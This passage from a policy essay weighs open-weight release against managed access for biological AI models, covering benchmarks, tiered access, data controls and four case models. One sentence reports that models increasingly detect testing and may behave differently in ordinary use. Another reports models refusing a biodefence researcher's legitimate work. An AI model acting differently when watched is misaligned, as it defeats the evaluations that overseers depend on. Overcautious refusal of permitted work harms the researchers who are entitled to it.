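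But this benefit counts in favour of open weights only if managed access would not have provided it. A vaccine company would normally pass a check on its identity and purpose. If all the useful defenders can get the model that way, opening the weights adds risk but almost no defensive benefit. The case for openness is stronger if valuable defensive work would come from people the checks would exclude, such as scientists in countries where the developer cannot verify them.

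Substitutes are common among biological tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an assessment of 57 leading tools in which 61.5 per cent of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Their availability lowers the marginal risk of releasing another similar tool. The assessment also found no correlation between how useful a tool might be to someone intending misuse and how easy it was to obtain. This suggests that developers have not been setting access according to danger, so past releases are a poor guide to what is safe.

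Reflection, a company that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights, used marginal risk to justify releasing its first open-weight language model. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", meaning that Beam doesn't materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. On a test of molecular biology, Beam scored 48.5 per cent, which is above SecureBio's 33 per cent reference for human experts, but ranked eighth among the 13 models tested. Kimi K3, which anyone could already download, scored 59.3 per cent.

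The argument is reasonable for this release, since a person looking for help with biology would gain little by choosing Beam over Kimi K3. It doesn't show that the combined risk from open models is acceptable, because small increases in risk can add up.

### Whether openness favours attackers or defenders

In the letter, which Microsoft published, the signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. They argue that openness nevertheless improves security, because defenders need comparable models to detect and respond to threats if attackers use advanced AI, and because many independent teams will find more weaknesses than a few companies would. They add that closed models are not automatically safe, because someone can breach or misuse them, and that relying on a handful of providers creates single points of failure.

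Their example of attack and defence comes from cybersecurity, where it is fairly convincing. A defender who finds a flaw in a program can write a fix and send it to every user over the network. The same model can help find and repair the flaw.

Dario Amodei doubts that this carries over to biology. In his reply for Anthropic, he worries that capable models may let attackers turn pandemic viruses into weapons quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. A model might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it. Open weights speed up design for everyone but do much less for the slower steps.

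Amodei presents this as a possibility, and there are good reasons to doubt that attackers would move as quickly as he fears, because they also have to do physical work, obtain materials and avoid notice. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks, and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier. They also describe companies that make DNA to order as a natural place for a safeguard, because a design on a computer has to become a physical molecule before it can harm anyone. Defenders can strengthen checks at these companies without waiting for a new vaccine.

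A biological version of the letter's argument predates these models. Morse reports that two scientists, Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, warned that the select-agent rules could hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics. Safeguards on AI models can also hinder defensive work. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes using a group of AI agents to check the facts in his review of biosecurity tests. He has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years, but nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he finished the checking himself. This is a good reason to give biosecurity researchers fuller access, but a weak reason to give everyone the weights.

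Closed access also fails to keep out some of the people it is meant to exclude. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December and August, Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help making dangerous viruses more potent in order to study them. Anthropic did not consider the cases evidence of an imminent threat, but it concluded that researchers linked to hostile states routinely get around its access controls.

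Managed access therefore carries some risk, so *Δp* is smaller than it would be if managed access were perfectly secure. But Anthropic could find these users and cut them off, which the developer of a downloaded model could not have done.

Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks such tests should settle whether openness favours attackers. They could settle part of that question by showing whether a model gives useful answers about viruses. But how quickly a country could produce and distribute a vaccine depends on factories, regulators and hospitals, which the tests don't examine. The letter's claim is much better supported for software than for biology, where neither side has measurements that would decide the matter.

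### How far biosecurity tests are from real-world risk

Most tests measure what a model knows. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model at the time scored 43.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, while virologists who answered questions in their own areas scored 22.1 per cent. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* why such results are hard to interpret. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to help much with the real task, but a model that can answer them might not help much either, because the questions leave out most of the practical difficulties.

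Two experiments with people show how wide the gap can be. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with language models answered just over 17 per cent correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for those with only the internet. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the percentage correct rose by a factor of about 3.4. On one test, which required long answers about virology, the two groups' scores were statistically similar.

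In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work in a physical laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. The tasks stood in for the steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without them. The group with the models succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8 against 55.3 per cent) and tended to get further through the steps, so the models may have helped a little. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

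The trial is weak evidence about models released a year or more after it took place, and it does not show that AI can't help novices in the laboratory. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Some of the failures came from this advice rather than from poor manual technique, and 2026 models no longer make several of these errors. Nobody has yet shown that people using the newer models would do better.

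Even a perfect repeat of the trial would not yield *Δp*. As a simplification, that probability is the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the rise in each attempt's chance of success. If there is one serious attempt every ten years, the threshold in the earlier example corresponds to a rise of only 0.1 percentage points:

0.1 attempts a year × 0.001 = 1 in 10,000 a year

The trial's main comparison had a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. With success rates near 6 per cent, detecting a rise of 0.1 percentage points would take more than a million participants, who would also have to resemble real attackers. Ho and Berg note that a laboratory trial can exaggerate the danger by supplying equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it by stopping after eight weeks, when a committed attacker would keep working. Any estimate of the number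 of serious attempts would have to come from intelligence agencies or guesswork.

Most safety tests don't attempt this kind of estimate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79 per cent reduced safety to a pass or fail rate, ignoring how severe a failure would be. It recommends defining risk as severity multiplied by likelihood, which is the right-hand side of the comparison above. Another problem, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently in ordinary use.

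Tests are still useful for sorting models. A developer whose protein model performs badly on everything related to dangerous viruses has good reason to think that *Δp* is small, and most scientific models may well be in this position. The tests are less helpful for the strongest general-purpose models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions no longer distinguish between models. Recent improvements were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

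Testers of an open-weight model also have to consider what users could change. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues found in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that leaving dangerous data out of training has not proved a durable safeguard once a model's weights are open. Refusals have a similar weakness. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests. That figure is useful for assessing people who run the model as supplied, but of little use for assessing a determined user who alters the weights. Much of the difference between open and managed access is that users can make such alterations.

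## Four scientific models and the access terms the evidence supports

Managed access can mean anything from an email check to approval of every project, so a developer who thinks a model is too risky to post publicly can still share it widely. By 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative had published a detailed framework for managed access to biological AI tools, a group of academics had proposed controls on pathogen data, and OpenAI was vetting users of GPT-Rosalind.

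### Tiers by risk and by user

Carter and Butchello sort biological AI tools into four risk levels. The developer chooses the level, ideally with help from biosecurity experts, by judging how much the tool could contribute to serious misuse. Three features point to a higher level: training on new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and good performance across many kinds of organism. The level determines who may hold the full model and who may only query it.

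| Risk level | Example | Who may hold the full model | Who may use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein binds to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | The same users, if they have a reason to need it | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
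| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same users, if they have a specific project that requires it | The same users, if they have a reason to need it |

Giving researchers API access instead of the weights has the same effect as lowering the model's risk by one level, so many who can't get the weights could still query the model.

To confirm an affiliation, a developer might check only an institutional email address. To confirm a reason, it would verify the person's identity by video call or official document and look for a link to science, such as publications or conference talks. To confirm a specific project, it would also ask for evidence such as a grant. Carter and Butchello took these checks from companies that make DNA to order, which examine risky orders even more strictly. Their framework draws on interviews and a workshop, not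 measurements of harm, and they expect developers to revise it.

### Levels for pathogen data

Restricting a model achieves little if anyone can train an equivalent one on public data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Level 4, the highest, covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. The rules would apply only to new data, so nobody would have to withdraw data that is already public.

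Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. A project's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting them, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientist could appeal to an independent body. Users of level 1 data would get managed access, with a log of their activity. Level 2 would add accreditation of the user's identity, level 3 would add approval of the intended use, and level 4 would add screening in advance.

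For levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send in their code and take out only results that had passed a check. If they trained a model there on high-hazard data, they could not take out its weights.

Early evidence suggests that data controls can limit what a model does. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left certain viral data out of training, and both models then performed worse on tasks about viruses. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn the same things from less sensitive data.

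### Vetted access to GPT-Rosalind

When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, it gave access only to selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Since September, OpenAI has accepted applications from eligible organisations worldwide. It checks each organisation's identity, research and intended use, and the organisation then chooses which staff get access. For example, WashU IT, the computing service of Washington University in St. Louis, provides the model to researchers through a dedicated workspace. Users can query the model through OpenAI's applications or the API, but they do not receive its weights.

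Laboratories at US universities can also apply for free places under an Academic Plan. The plan excludes API access, so these laboratories can't build the model into their own analysis software. Elsewhere, researchers generally need an employer with a business agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes one exception, a programme that sponsors vetted developers anywhere to work on defences such as early detection of outbreaks.

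### Who pays and who gets the credit

A university laboratory may not be able to afford to provide managed access to its own model. Small organisations told Carter and Butchello about the costs of cloud hosting and of hiring lawyers to write licences. Someone also has to check new applicants for as long as the tool is in use, which is difficult for a group with high staff turnover.

Checking users would take much less time if laboratories shared the work. If checking one user takes two hours and a model attracts 1,000 users a year, the checks take 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job. Ten laboratories with the same 1,000 users would spend 20,000 hours checking them separately, but a shared platform could check everyone once, in 2,000 hours. Carter and Butchello want funders to support such platforms and to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. Bloomfield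 and colleagues want Congress to pay for building a secure environment, with user fees to help run it.

These address cost well, especially because Carter and Butchello expect relatively few tools to need the stricter checks. But foreign scientists may not trust a platform run by the US government. Some researchers may also hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

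Stephen Turner, who serves on academic promotion committees, raises a different objection in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). Committees took years to start rewarding open-source software, and he thinks most still wouldn't see a managed release as a comparable contribution. Most journals also require authors to make their data and tools openly available. A platform could help with this requirement by giving peer reviewers the full code, data and weights. It could also record how many people use a tool, which a promotion committee could treat as evidence of impact. Neither measure would quickly change how committees judge work, so for now an academic who manages access does extra work for less credit.

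### Whether vetting excludes newcomers

Carter and Butchello warn that legitimacy checks often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. If so, vetting could remove much of the gain that the mouse agreements produced. In the mouse study's main estimates, citations by new last authors rose by 38 per cent and those by old ones by 14 per cent. If each group had been producing 50 papers a year, the new authors would add about 19 papers and the old ones about 7. Vetting that prevented half of the new authors' extra papers would remove more than a third of the total gain.

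This probably exaggerates the problem, because the finding about newcomers weakened once Murray and colleagues allowed for trends, and many of these authors were new only to a particular mouse. They would have passed an affiliation check but might have failed a rule requiring earlier publications on the same topic. A developer can therefore check who its applicants are without losing most newcomers, provided it doesn't require a record in the field.

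OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* sets a stricter test. OpenAI plans to give 100,000 researchers free access to its leading models. Applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers with a relevant publication from the past three years, so a doctoral student couldn't apply alone. The eligible fields are broad enough that a mouse geneticist who moves into protein design could qualify. These criteria may be a reasonable way to ration free places, but they would be a poor safety check because they measure seniority more than trustworthiness.

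Standard criteria are the usual response to the charge of bias. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen call for clear, objective criteria, defined in advance, for every level of access to a vaccine development platform planned at the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. But participants in the platform's workshops also wanted decisions about who counts as trusted to depend on context. A developer could do both by offering several ways to qualify and having a person review applicants who don't qualify under any of them. Deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal them also matter. Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to consider requests for human genetic data, and that scientists have found some of the decisions arbitrary.

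Newcomers can also create risks without intending harm. According to GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, AI may lead more hobbyists, new entrants and poorly resourced laboratories to work with dangerous materials without adequate protection against accidents. Safety training would reduce this risk better than a publication requirement would, and Carter and Butchello include training among their checks for riskier tools.

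### A protein structure predictor

Access terms should depend on the model and may need to change as evidence arrives. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) links thresholds for hazardous capabilities to policy responses, so that governments can prepare before a tool reaches a threshold. A developer can similarly state in advance which findings would lead it to change its terms.

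For a structure predictor such as AlphaFold 3, academics who only want predictions face few obstacles. They can look up existing structures, use the server or request the weights. The terms mainly restrict companies, and academics who want to fine-tune the model or share an adapted version.

The mouse evidence is more relevant here than for most models because the obstacle is contractual. But AlphaFold 3's academic users already have roughly the access that the mouse agreements provided, so the 30 per cent increase is not an estimate of what looser terms would add. Celera's contract is a better guide to the effect on companies, since diagnostic tests were less common for the genes it covered.

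Compared with the server, the weights let users study a wider range of binding molecules and keep unpublished compounds private. Users could also fine-tune the model on their own measurements if the licence allowed it. Good substitutes exist, including Boltz-2 and ESMFold2.

Nothing known about these models suggests a large risk. Carter and Butchello use a predictor of protein interactions as their example of the lowest level and would make it fully available to anyone. If AlphaFold 3 belongs at that level, its terms are stricter than biosecurity requires.

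The evidence supports open weights for this kind of model, with commercial use and fine-tuning allowed. A company that paid to develop one could reasonably keep the commercial rights for a fixed period, because it might not build the next model otherwise. These terms would change if tests showed that a new predictor, perhaps trained on private measurements, was far better than other predictors at tasks in a high-risk category.

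### A genome model trained without certain viruses

Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2 on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). For safety reasons, they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, including humans.

Evo 2's current terms are among the most open of any large scientific model. Arc Institute releases the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. It lists eight versions with 1 billion to 40 billion parameters, and also publishes the training data and software for further training. NVIDIA distributes a packaged copy for commercial and non-commercial use under its own terms, and hosts the model through an API.

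Licence terms are therefore no longer a significant obstacle, and the mouse results give no basis for predicting further gains from loosening them. Computing and skill still matter. The 7-billion-parameter versions run on many kinds of chip, but all the others, including the smallest, need NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100. Arc Institute reported that by March 2026 one hosting site had received more than six million API requests for the largest version and two million for the 7-billion-parameter one. These figures don't measure the number of users, but they suggest that people want hosted access even when the weights are free.

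An API is enough for projects that only need Evo 2's scores, such as a study of how variants of a gene affect the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Other projects need to alter the model. Arc Institute's researchers fine-tuned it to design viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day treat resistant infections. They tested 285 designs, and 16 worked. AlphaGenome can replace Evo 2 for some predictions about DNA, but its terms are stricter.

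Evo 2 is close to the second risk level in Carter and Butchello's framework, at which only identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation would get the weights. Its successful designs might even count towards a higher level. The best argument for Arc Institute's more open terms is that it filtered the model's training data. In safety tests, the model's outputs were "effectively random" for the proteins of disease-causing viruses. However, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that this kind of safeguard does not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

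Restricting Evo 2 now would achieve little, because many people have copies and anyone with enough computing power could train a similar model from the public data. It is sensible to keep the weights open and subsidise an API for biologists who can't run them. A more capable successor should start with API access while its developer tests which capabilities fine-tuning could restore.

Evidence that users could fine-tune Evo 2 to have dangerous abilities that other models lack would be a reason to control the new data such fine-tuning would need, and to keep a successor's weights private, but Evo 2's own weights could not be recalled. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly argue that good control of sensitive data would reduce the concern about releasing models openly.

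### A model tuned on restricted pathogen data

Suppose a vaccine laboratory fine-tunes a protein model on level 4 data so that its vaccines will still work as a dangerous virus evolves. Other researchers would need permission to use both the data and the model. Academics who wanted OncoMice needed permission too, but the mice could not cause an epidemic, so the mouse study is almost no help with this case. The select-agent rules are a closer precedent because they cover dangerous pathogens such as anthrax and Ebola. Research on these two grew under the rules but also became more expensive, for reasons that are hard to separate.

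With the weights, another laboratory could adapt the model to a new variant, and reviewers could examine how it works. Both could do most of this inside a trusted research environment if the environment had enough computing power. Few laboratories would have the data, so the model would have few substitutes. That would make it especially valuable to vaccine developers, but releasing it would also carry more marginal risk than releasing another structure predictor. Nobody has measured that risk. Carter and Butchello put such a model at their highest level because of what it might enable, not any record of harm.

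The two proposals differ on who could hold the weights. Carter and Butchello would let a user with a verified project hold them, although they also suggest hosted systems that prevent downloading. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the weights inside the secure environment. The second rule is better for this model, because it is hard to restrict a user to the approved project once they have a copy.

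The evidence therefore supports access for approved projects, inside a secure environment, with a guaranteed response time and no downloads. During a major outbreak, Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible, because fast sharing can bring large public health benefits. For the model, an outbreak would justify approving vaccine groups within hours, but it would be a weaker reason to post the weights, because they would remain available after the outbreak ended. The restrictions should also be lifted if experiments show that models trained without the restricted data perform just as well, because the restrictions would then slow research without reducing the risk.

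### A general-purpose language model

Most biologists can afford some use of a leading language model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Their main obstacles are refusals and changing versions, and some advanced biological uses require a separate application. Through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations can use its main models for legitimate biology, while GPT-Rosalind is for organisations that need its most capable biology models.

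The mouse evidence applies only weakly to this case, because DuPont's terms affected a whole tool, whereas filters block only some questions, and because citations are a poor record of how biologists use such a model. The comparison is closer for virologists, whose work the filters affect most. But vetted access could solve their problem without giving them the weights, much as the mouse agreements left DuPont in control of commercial use.

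Few biology laboratories could run a model of this size, so the weights would mainly give most of them a fixed version and a choice of hosting companies. Open-weight substitutes are already good enough for some everyday work. In a single-question comparison on the blog bede.im, Kimi K3 at its highest setting and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek both scored 85 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75 per cent. The DeepSeek report cost five cents, so biologists may have a cheap alternative when a closed model refuses.

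Harm is a greater concern here than with a structure predictor. OpenAI first treated a model as having "High Capability" in biology in July 2025. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found Astra highly capable in biology, though not a distinct step beyond earlier models. Neither judgment gives the probability of an attack. Developers still need to test the versions they give to vetted users, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that they have tested for biological risks less consistently in trusted-access programmes than in ordinary public use.

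The evidence supports a public API that answers routine biology questions, with fuller access for vetted researchers, including those in small laboratories. Owners should offer dated model versions, disclose changes to their filters, and keep the weights private unless they can show that releasing them would add little risk. If open models matched a closed model's biological abilities, withholding its weights would protect much less. If a new trial showed that current models greatly help novices with laboratory work, owners should tighten checks on the riskiest uses.

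The four models call for different terms because researchers face different obstacles and the possible harms differ so much.

| Model | Main obstacle | Relevance of mouse evidence | Terms | What would change them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure predictor | Limits on companies and fine-tuning | Moderate | Open weights, including for companies | Far better results than rivals in a high-risk category |
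| Evo 2 | Computing and skill | Slight | Open weights and a subsidised API | For a successor, evidence that fine-tuning adds dangerous abilities other models lack |
| Model tuned on restricted pathogen data | Permission | Almost none | Approved projects in a secure environment | A major outbreak, or evidence that the restricted data add nothing |
| General-purpose language model | Refusals and changing versions | Slight | Public API, with fuller access for vetted biologists | Equally capable open models, or evidence of large help to novices |
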